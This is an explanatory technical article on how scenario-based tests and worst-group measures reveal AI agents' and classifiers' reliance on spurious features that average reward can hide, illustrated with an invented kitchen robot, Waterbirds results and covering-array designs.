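# Scenario-based tests and average-case evaluation for detecting reliance on spurious features

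## Spurious features and the two ways of testing for them

An AI agent is a computer system that observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. Examples include a robot arm, a program that plays a video game and a language model that operates other software. Developers usually judge an agent by its average score over many runs. An agent that has learned the wrong rule can still score well if that rule leads to the same actions as the right one in nearly every run. In scenario-based testing, testers look for such rules by building situations in which the two rules lead to different actions and scoring each kind of situation separately.

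### Policies, episodes and distributions

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. An episode is one complete run of the agent on a task. The reward is the score that the designers' scoring function gives to what happens in the episode, which in the simplest tasks is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) describe generating an episode by drawing a starting state from a distribution, then repeatedly drawing an action from the policy and the next state from the probabilities that govern the environment. Average reward is the mean score over episodes generated this way. It therefore depends on both the policy and the distribution of situations, so the same policy can have a high average on one distribution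 and a low average on another.

The training distribution is the set of situations the agent learned from and how often each occurred. The deployment distribution is the set of situations the agent meets in real use and how often each occurs. Researchers call a situation "out of distribution" when it differs systematically from those in training.

Two common ways to train an agent are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Reinforcement learning makes actions more probable if they led to higher reward. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce what an expert, often a human, did in recorded demonstrations.

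### Causal and spurious features

A feature is any property of a situation that a policy could respond to. A causal feature makes an action right. A spurious feature is correlated with the right action in training but does not make it right, and a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature. Shortcuts can be useful in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of statistical models, spurious correlations can improve performance on the training distribution.

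Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define shortcut learning formally for robots. They split what the robot observes into task-relevant factors *u*, such as the instruction and the target's position, and task-irrelevant factors *v*, such as the background and the camera's viewpoint. The right action depends only on *u*, so a policy has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on *v*. It can learn one whenever *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data (p(*u*, *v*) ≠ p(*u*)p(*v*)).

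Such dependence arises easily when developers pool data from several laboratories. Suppose that two laboratories share no tasks or camera positions, and that task and position vary independently within each laboratory. In the pooled data, the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the possible tasks. Xing and colleagues measure this dependence by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when *u* and *v* are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two equally large, non-overlapping datasets it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies (a measure of variety, in bits) of *u* and *v* within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per laboratory, C is 0 and the normalized mutual information is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per laboratory, C is 8 and it falls to one third.

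The group also produced the effect on a physical robot arm. They trained a policy on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A. The arm tended to carry out the first instruction instead. The success rate on such swapped pairings was 0.2 and rose to 0.75 after the researchers added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints.

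Training data do not always determine which feature is the causal one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line on the way). Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, which training had not distinguished. Testers therefore need to specify the intended behaviour before they can call another behaviour wrong.

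### An invented example: the kitchen robot

In this invented example, a robot is always told to fetch the mug from a counter that holds a mug and one distracting object, such as a jug or a tin. The causal feature is being a mug. In training, the mug is nearly always red, on the left and the larger object, so colour, position and size are spurious features.

In each test, exactly one of the two objects is red, one is on the left and one is larger. Each of these three spurious features agrees with the request if it belongs to the mug, and conflicts with it if it belongs to the distracting object and so points to the wrong behaviour. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of agreement and conflict. Each combination is called a cell and is scored separately.

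Several policies would do almost equally well in training. The robot may have learned to fetch the mug, the red object, the object on the left, the largest object, or whichever object has at least two of those three features. If the mug is blue but still on the left and the largest, only the colour rule fails. If it is also on the right, the colour, position and two-out-of-three rules all send the robot to the jug.

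*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar test on a real two-armed robot. It used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. The instruction was to place a cup on the left or the right target. In the left-target demonstrations the cup was purple and there was a blue towel in the background; in the right-target demonstrations the cup was green and the table was bare. One model succeeded in every trial with these pairings. When the pairings were crossed, it failed every trial, each time attempting the task that matched the cup and background. A model of the same design, trained with only the cup's colour linked to the task, succeeded in 57.5% of crossed trials. The researchers trained one copy of each model per condition and ran twenty trials per pairing, so the size of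 the gap is uncertain, though a drop from every trial to none is hard to attribute to chance. The crossed trials also changed the cup's colour and the towel together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The kitchen robot's eight cells vary the three features independently for that reason.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In the kitchen example, the pattern breaks because somebody arranges the counter differently, but an agent's own actions can also break a pattern. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this in policies that copy an expert. The paper uses the term "nuisance correlate" for a feature that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. Causal confusion is the failure that results when a policy mistakes such a feature for the cause.

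Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A neural network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. The human driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. The rule also works on held-out recordings, because a human is driving in those too and the light still comes on with the brake. The nuisance correlate does no harm as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

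On the road, the network itself must start to brake. When a pedestrian steps out, the brake light on the dashboard is off because nobody has braked yet, so the network does not brake and the light stays off. In the recordings, the light came on when pedestrians appeared because the expert braked for them, but that link is gone once the network makes the decisions. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well despite having less information.

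De Haan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small symbol. The policy that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than a policy without it, but scored lower in play. They also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy with access to the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but covered about half the distance and had roughly twice the collisions. In these cases, the usual check on held-out data ranked the worse policy higher. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem, in which a policy largely repeats the expert's last action, the most frequent form of causal confusion.

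Other correlates do not depend on the agent's actions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl, and it may infer the cup's position from the bowl's. This shortcut works until somebody moves the bowl. By contrast, if the hypothetical kitchen robot also put clean mugs away, always on the right, its own actions would break the left-hand pattern.

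### Telling a shortcut from other failures

A robot may return without the mug because it followed a shortcut or because it lacks the skill to grip a small mug. A success rate alone cannot separate these explanations, since the mug is smaller than the jug in exactly the cells where size conflicts with the request. Recording which object the robot reached for helps to distinguish them.

Gerigk and colleagues kept such a record in a simulated task where camera viewpoint was the spurious feature. Along with the success rate, they reported how often the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong target. On crossed pairings, the model SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials but never reached for the target that the viewpoint suggested. MiniVLA, another model, succeeded in about 0% and reached for that target almost every time. The success rates look similar, but only MiniVLA's failures fit the viewpoint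 shortcut.

Random error produces a different pattern of failures. If the kitchen robot's gripper slips now and then, it drops mugs in every cell, whereas a colour shortcut causes failures where colour conflicts, and in all of them the robot ends up with the red object. Enough repetitions in each cell will distinguish the two patterns. The repetitions should also differ in small ways, since Knott and colleagues observe that a learned agent's behaviour can vary considerably with details that shouldn't matter, such as where other objects lie on a counter.

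A wrongly specified reward is a fault in the scoring function itself. Suppose the kitchen robot had been rewarded for bringing any red object. A robot that fetched the red jug would then be doing what it was trained to do, and more varied training under the same reward would not help. One can tell the two cases apart by scoring the failed episode with the training reward. A high score means the reward was wrong, while a low score means the reward was right but the agent learned something else from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both faults.

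Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past all obstacles, incurring repeated penalties and scoring far worse than random movement would have. The best-known case of goal misgeneralization is a game agent that runs to the end of a level and ignores the coin it was trained to collect.

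"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require the agent to represent a goal internally, but its behaviour must amount to doing some other task well. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation, in the sense that a little further training would get it to do that task. Langosco and colleagues drop this condition and require only that the agent earn low reward while acting as if it were maximizing a different reward. A kitchen robot that smoothly delivers the jug, but could not have gripped the mug anyway, would meet Langosco's definition but not Shah's.

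The distinction between goal misgeneralization and lack of skill matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improvements that normally make an agent more reliable, such as a better model of its surroundings, can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

### Random episodes and constructed scenarios

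The usual way to evaluate an agent is to draw episodes at random from some distribution and report the average reward. This estimates how well the agent usually does on that distribution. If two rules lead to the same actions in every sampled episode, the average cannot show which one the agent has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could succeed by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures from the same source fit all three rules. When the positions were changed, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

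The alternative is to construct test situations to find out what the agent's behaviour depends on. Each situation, called a scenario, has chosen feature values and a stated correct behaviour, and a scenario set covers chosen combinations of suspected spurious features. De Haan and colleagues describe the logic for their car, where a tester would set the brake light on or off by hand, leave the road as it is, and see whether the expert's braking changes. A tester can run the same test on the trained policy. Two test inputs that differ only in one suspected feature form a counterfactual pair. If the agent behaves differently on the two, beyond chance variation, its behaviour depends on that feature.

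*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports tests on hand-made inputs that might never occur naturally, and notes that they allow more detailed tests of a hypothesis but take longer to prepare. Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of testing unusual inputs from software engineering, where programmers write down each input with the output it should produce. They tested agents in a cooperative cooking game. In one scenario, the agent stands in the way of a partner that insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the correct behaviour is to move aside.

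Neither method shows how often an agent will meet a given situation in deployment. The tester chooses the situations in a scenario set, so the set doesn't measure how often they occur. Random episodes reflect only the frequencies in the distribution they were sampled from, and Knott and colleagues argue that the true deployment distribution is never available beforehand, because deploying an agent changes the inputs it receives. Anyone who relies on a scenario set therefore needs to know which failures it can reveal that an average hides, and how far its results indicate what the agent will do in real use.

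## Why average reward can hide a shortcut

An average over random episodes combines results from situations that may differ greatly. To see how much each kind of situation contributes, divide all possible episodes into cells, so that every episode belongs to exactly one. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of episodes that fall in cell *i*, and *r*ᵢ the agent's mean reward in that cell. Out of *N* episodes, about *Np*ᵢ fall in cell *i* and together earn about *Np*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Adding up the cells and dividing by *N* gives

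average reward = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*r*ₖ

Average reward weights the mean reward in each cell by the cell's frequency, *p*ᵢ. If the reward for an episode always lies between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, the mean reward in a cell does too. A change confined to cell *i* can therefore lower the average by at most *p*ᵢ(*b* − *a*), which happens when the agent goes from always earning the maximum there to always earning the minimum. When success earns 1 and failure 0, a change in a cell that makes up one episode in 200 can lower the average by at most half a percentage point.

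### Two kitchen robots with nearly the same average

Suppose that the invented kitchen robot has learned roughly what a mug looks like, but that colour and position together outweigh shape. It nearly always fetches a mug that is blue, or one that stands on the right, but rarely one that is both. It succeeds in 5% of the episodes in which colour and position both conflict with the request, and in 99% of all others. These double conflicts make up 0.5% of deployment. (They fill two of the eight cells, one where size agrees and one where it conflicts, which the calculation pools.) The robot's average is

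0.995 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.9853

A second robot uses no shortcut but has a slightly clumsier gripper, and it succeeds in 98.5% of episodes in every cell. A developer who compares averages would pick the shortcut robot, which succeeds in 98.53% of episodes overall.

Over 10,000 episodes in deployment, the shortcut robot fails about 147 times and the shortcut-free robot 150 times. Nearly a third of the shortcut robot's failures occur in the 50 double conflicts, where the other robot fails about once. More random episodes would not correct the ranking, because 98.53% is the shortcut robot's true average. A tester would need more than a million episodes with each robot to tell the two averages apart reliably, and the result would favour the shortcut robot.

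### How many random episodes it takes to meet a conflict

A smaller test may not include the double conflict at all. If it occurs with frequency *p*, then *n* independent random episodes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 160, that is 0.995¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45, so a developer who runs 160 random episodes has a 45% chance of never seeing the situation in which the robot nearly always fails. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one double conflict, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 598 episodes.

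Even then the tester would see only about three double conflicts, and the robot would also have failed about six times for ordinary reasons. Someone who reads all nine failures might notice that three ended with a red object from the left. Collecting twenty double conflicts, enough to roughly estimate a success rate, would take about 4,000 random episodes. The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. If the tester runs them all in one kitchen with the same four mugs, they cover less variety than the same number of independent episodes would.

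The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. This is known as the rule of three. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. A robot that never brings the wrong object in 1,000 random episodes probably does so in fewer than 0.3% of episodes. But that limit applies to the average over all episodes. If double conflicts make up 0.5% of episodes, a robot could bring the wrong object in 60% of them and still stay within the limit (0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003).

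### When two features never come apart

Running more random episodes eventually helps if *p* is small, but never if *p* is zero. If every mug in the data is red and no distracting object is, the mug rule and the colour rule earn the same reward in every episode, just as shape and position both fitted the pictures of stars and moons. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data fit both explanations equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind won't change that.

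Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove a related result for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs. They consider test distributions that differ from training only in how often each label occurs with each value of a spurious feature. They show that in some tasks, the classifier with the lowest possible error on the training distribution is almost perfect there but fails on another distribution of this family. A larger training sample would not help, because the proof concerns error over the whole training distribution. They also propose measuring reliance on the spurious feature by comparing a model's losses for the same label under different values of that feature. Estimating this measure requires at least one example of every combination of label and feature value. They call this a mild condition because developers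 can generate missing examples artificially, but their bound on the estimation error depends on how many examples the rarest combination has.

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was tied to the label. The classifiers averaged 97.64% accuracy on new images with the same link, but only 0.28% on images that broke it. This was far worse than guessing, so they had clearly relied on colour. In a similar test on photographs of faces, where hair colour was tied to the label, accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to how the models ranked once the link changed. Of six networks, the most accurate on familiar data (99.80%) came fifth after the change, and the least accurate (98.70%) came second.

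A model can learn a shortcut even when a few training examples conflict with it, though those examples make the shortcut detectable. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the causal feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious feature does not, so a classifier does not need the spurious one. In one task, a simple linear classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added feature that imitated background colour. The researchers reversed the link between colour and label at test time. Accuracy fell steadily as the link in training grew stronger, well before it became perfect. They attribute the effect to geometric and statistical imbalances that a correlation creates in the training data.

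### Worst-group risk and the Waterbirds benchmark

The standard way to make such failures visible in classification comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They form one group for each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two values give four groups. A model's risk is its expected loss, a penalty for errors; if each error costs 1, the risk is the error rate. Average risk is the weighted sum derived above, with groups as the cells. Worst-group risk is the largest of the group risks:

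*R*_avg = Σ *p*_g*R*_g  *R*_max = max *R*_g

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) builds on this framework and uses the gap *R*_max − *R*_avg to quantify reliance on a shortcut. The gap is 93.5 percentage points for the shortcut robot, if the double conflicts form one group, and zero for the other robot. A large gap does not prove reliance on a shortcut, though, because one group may simply be harder than the others.

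Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test whether image classifiers rely on the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

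The test set divides each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which gives enough examples of the rare groups to score. The researchers then weighted each group's accuracy by its frequency in training, so their average estimates what a random test on the training distribution would have shown. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group. Test accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows:

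| How training was limited | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, long training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The six averages are within about four points of one another, while the worst-group scores range from 6.7% to 86.0%. After one pass over the data, ordinary training has a better average than the other method by 0.6 points, but its worst-group score is 79 points lower. With standard settings, scoring each group separately on the training images would not have revealed the weakness either, because both methods reached 100% on those images in every group. The weakness appeared only on new examples.

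### Where Waterbirds stands now

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Roder and Schweighofer found that ordinary training reached 74.9% accuracy in the worst group and 93.6% on average. They do not weight the groups by training frequency, so this average is not comparable with the 97.3% above. An established method that retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups reached 90.7% in the worst group, and their own method scored more than two points higher.

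Researchers have therefore turned to a harder version with no conflict images in training, where the identification problem arises in full. When Roder and Schweighofer removed these images, the worst-group score for ordinary training fell to 33.4%. The score for group DRO, which cannot give weight to absent groups, fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Other methods now do well on this version. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports 86.3%, against 56.7% for the best method it compares with. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, claim the first score above 90%, and Roder and Schweighofer report about 92%. All three use information that the training set lacks. *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses a small number of image pairs that show which differences should not matter. Zaazou and Thomas first train on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, while Roder and Schweighofer mark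 foreground and background in 287 images and use them to recombine the rest. The original images alone still do not determine which feature is the right one, so these results are consistent with the identification argument.

Large pretrained models can attempt Waterbirds without its training set, but they don't automatically solve it. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% on average but 70.6% in the worst group. *SpurLens* (2025) also found clear gaps in every multimodal language model it examined, with the caveat that the artificial, pasted look of the pictures may cause errors in such models whatever the background.

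A good score on Waterbirds may not carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds did well on their three criteria for a benchmark: ordinary training should fail unevenly across groups, and the benchmark should separate methods and agree with similar benchmarks. It remains useful as a controlled experiment. In October 2026, *Mind the Tail* used it to study how to choose small training subsets. With the same number of images from each group, choosing easy images gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, so worst-group accuracy depends on more than the share of conflicts in training.

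### Other measures of rare failure

Worst-group risk is easy to confuse with overall failure probability and conditional value at risk. The overall failure probability, *f*, is the chance that a random episode fails. When rewards are 0 or 1, it equals one minus the average reward, so it hides the same failures as the average. Conditional value at risk is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of episodes, for example the worst 5%. With only two outcomes, it adds no information beyond the average because, for a given α, it depends only on *f*. If *f* is below α, the worst episodes consist of all the failures plus some successes, and the conditional value at risk is *f*/α. If *f* is above α, it is 1.

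| | Shortcut robot | Shortcut-free robot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure probability | 1.47% | 1.50% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of episodes | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| Failure rate in double conflicts | 95% | 1.5% |

The shortcut robot still looks slightly better by the first two measures. Conditional value at risk is more informative when losses vary in size, because it distinguishes a robot that sometimes brings a jug from one that sometimes drops a boiling kettle. Applying it to the mean losses of cells instead of single episodes gives, for the worst 5%, 10.4% for the shortcut robot and 1.5% for the other. This version approaches worst-group risk as α shrinks, and Sagawa and colleagues give a formula of this form in a footnote. Like worst-group risk, it requires somebody to define the cells first.

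### When an average does reveal a shortcut

An average reveals a shortcut if conflicts are common enough in the episodes being averaged. The shortcut robot's average is 0.99 − 0.94*p*, where *p* is the frequency of double conflicts. It falls below the other robot's 98.5% once *p* exceeds about 0.53%. At 6% it trails by five points, which a test of a few hundred episodes would probably show. On Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds test set, where half the images are conflicts, the plain average for ordinary training dropped from 93.6% to 68.4% when they left conflicts out of the training data. That drop was enough to reveal a problem without group scores, but it would not have identified the background as the cause.

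A large penalty can also make a rare failure show up in the average reward. If the penalty for a mistake in a double conflict were 1,000 points instead of one, those 0.5% of episodes would dominate the true average. But a sample average reflects the penalty only if the sample contains such a mistake.

Some shortcuts don't lower the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a language-model agent may run an unnecessary web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. If the reward depends only on the answer, the search may not affect either the average or the worst-group score, so a tester has to record the agent's searches to detect the shortcut.

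### When a rare failure is cheap enough

The average is the right measure only if episodes occur as often in the test as in deployment, the reward reflects how bad each failure is, and a gain in one episode can make up for a loss in another. The shortcut robot can then be the better choice. For example, if a wrong object and a dropped mug each waste a minute of the household's time, 147 failures are better than 150.

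However, small changes can reverse the shortcut robot's advantage. Suppose an ordinary failure carries a penalty of 1 and a failure in a double conflict carries a penalty of *k*. Over 10,000 episodes, the shortcut robot's total penalty is 99.5 + 47.5*k* and the other robot's is 149.25 + 0.75*k*. The shortcut robot's total is lower only while *k* is below about 1.06, so a 7% higher penalty for failures in double conflicts makes the other robot the better choice. With equal penalties, an increase in the frequency of double conflicts from 0.5% to 0.54% does the same. If developers have measured the score in each cell, they can recompute the average when frequencies change.

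How failures are distributed across households also matters. A household that owns one blue mug and keeps it on the right would see the robot fail 95% of the time, and good results in other kitchens would not help that household. Sagawa and colleagues give fairness between groups as one reason to look beyond the average.

Choosing a robot by its worst cell alone can be just as wrong. A robot that succeeds in 90% of episodes in every cell has a far better worst-cell score than the shortcut robot, but it would fail about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes, compared with 147 for the shortcut robot. If a wrong jug causes only a minute's delay, most households would be better off with the shortcut robot.

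## How a scenario set is built and scored

Testers list the features an agent might wrongly rely on, define agreement and conflict for each, and write scenarios that change these features while the correct action stays the same. They then choose which combinations of features, or cells, to run, repeat each one with different incidental details, score each cell separately, and compare the results.

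### Listing the suspected features

The training data are the easiest place to start, because testers can measure how strongly each recorded feature correlates with the correct action. If the mug was the red object in 98% of the kitchen robot's training episodes, testers add colour to the list.

A search for correlations misses features that never varied in the training data. Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits that were all red. Colour therefore carried no information about the digit, but the classifier still came to depend on it. It recognised 98.9% of red digits but only 9.1% of the same digits in blue, about the same as guessing. A robot trained only in daylight may depend on daylight in the same way, so the list should also include constant features.

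Reviewing observed failures and past incidents can turn up further candidates, but it takes time. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) reports 7,899 failures in simulated robot tasks, far too many to inspect. Two experts each spent about an hour and a half annotating a sample of 192 from videos, and the researchers used the annotations to sort failures into types.

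When nobody has recorded any features, Hu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network to group similar images, then training on one group and testing on the others. A large drop in accuracy indicates that something about the group matters, though a person still has to work out what it is.

### Writing the scenarios

Each feature needs at least one agreeing and one conflicting value. If a feature has many values, as brightness does, the values need to be grouped first. Software testers divide input values into equivalence classes and assume that a program that handles one member of a class will handle the rest.

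That assumption is risky for learned systems. When Hu and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full set of red digits, it recognised 85.8% of blue digits but only 59.7% of yellow ones. A tester who used blue to represent every colour except red would have badly underestimated the problem.

The correct action has to stay the same while the features change. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 1,500 questions about photographs, degrading the photograph (with blur or noise, for example), the wording of the question (such as with typing errors), or both. The wording edits left out negations, numbers and very short words, because changing those could have altered the meaning. Two annotators checked 300 edited questions and judged that all of them kept their original meaning. Blur and typing errors don't point to a wrong answer, so they are not spurious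 features in the sense used here, but testing them in combination raises the same design problems.

Incidental details, such as the pattern on the counter or the make of the jug, should vary within each cell and match across cells. If testers prepare twenty kitchens and run every cell once in each, differences between cells cannot come from differences between kitchens, and every change of one feature gives twenty counterfactual pairs. Repeating an episode in the same kitchen instead measures how much the robot's behaviour varies by chance. Even models without deliberate randomness need this check. Wan and Wang set their models to choose the most probable word at each step, but when they re-ran the failures of two models, only about 90% recurred. Fewer than 1% of comparable successes turned into failures.

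### One feature at a time, all combinations, or all pairs

Write 0 for agreement and 1 for conflict, in the order colour, position, size. A scenario with a blue mug on the right that is still the larger object is then 110. The robot from the previous section nearly always fails when colour and position conflict together, whatever the size. Another robot might fail only when all three features conflict. Three common designs differ in which of these failures they include:

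| Design | Scenarios | Colour and position conflict | All three conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 000, 100, 010, 001 | Missed | Missed |
| Pairwise | 000, 011, 101, 110 | Found | Missed |
| Full factorial | All eight | Found | Found |

Changing one feature at a time makes causes easy to identify, because each conflict scenario differs from 000 in a single feature, but it never puts two conflicts together. The pairwise design also has four scenarios, and for any two features it includes all four combinations of agreement and conflict. The full factorial design includes every combination of these features, which takes eight scenarios. With twenty episodes per scenario, it runs 160 episodes. Forty of them contain the double conflict, and the shortcut robot would fail about 38 of those. A random test of the same length had a 45% chance of containing no double conflict.

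Wan and Wang's results show that testing one change at a time can miss many failures. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes to the photograph or the wording. They then tried all 400 combinations of one photograph change and one wording change. Qwen2.5-VL failed 28.7% of its selected questions under at least one combination, and Qwen3-VL failed 25.8%. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average over those tests would have looked excellent.

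The pairwise design finds the double conflict but doesn't fully explain it. If the robot fails only at 110, neither colour nor position alone can be the cause, because it succeeded at 101, where colour conflicts, and at 011, where position conflicts. But it might still fail whenever colour conflicts and size agrees, since the design didn't include 100. Also running 100, 010 and 111 would show which combination of conflicts causes the failure. Averaging the four results by size would misleadingly suggest that a size conflict helps the robot, which succeeds in 99% of episodes in the two scenarios where size conflicts and in 52% on average where size agrees. *Our Research Program*, a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fault localization, or finding the cause of a failed test, as a separate research area.

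### Covering arrays

The number of combinations doubles with each binary feature, so ten features have 1,024. A covering array is a smaller design that still includes every combination of values for any small group of features. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a table with one row per test and one column per feature. The table has strength *t* if, for any *t* columns, each of the 2ᵗ patterns of 0s and 1s appears in at least one row. Testers call this *t*-way coverage. The pairwise design above is a covering array of strength 2.

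Six tests are enough to cover every pair of values among ten binary features:

| Test | Features 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

The first of the six tests sets every feature to 0. Each of the ten features is then 1 in exactly three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each feature. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five. Any two features are both 0 in the first test, and both 1 in at least one other test because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Each feature is also 1 in some test where the other is 0, because the two sets are the same size but not identical. In general, *n* tests can cover all pairs for up to C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) binary features, where C counts the ways to choose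 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests can therefore cover only four features.

Higher strengths cost more, though still far less than 1,024 tests. Lawrence and colleagues give these minimum sizes for ten binary features, with ranges where the exact minimum was unknown:

| Coverage | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every triple | 12 |
| Every four | 24 |
| Every five | 48–56 |
| Every six | 96–116 |

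Published designs are not always this small. *FairSense* (2025), a study of fairness in machine-learning systems, gives 12 as the number of configurations that cover all pairs of ten binary parameters, but 12 tests are enough to cover all triples.

Testers rarely need to build these tables by hand. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, provide the pairwise construction in the mathematics software Sage, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists dedicated tools, including ACTS and PICT. The design has to exclude any combinations that are physically impossible, such as a mug standing completely hidden behind a jug that is smaller than it.

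Using fewer tests makes the results harder to interpret. In the table above, every test after the first has six conflicts at once. If the robot relies heavily on feature 1, that alone will make it fail tests 2, 3 and 4, and any other shortcut active in those tests may go unnoticed. A covering array is best used to detect failures, followed by similar scenarios to find the cause of each one.

### How many features does a failure need?

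Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most failures need no more than two or three features. The main evidence for this is from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and compared the results with earlier studies. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and no fault needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

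*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the typical example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations for strong assurance, but does not guarantee that this will find every defect.

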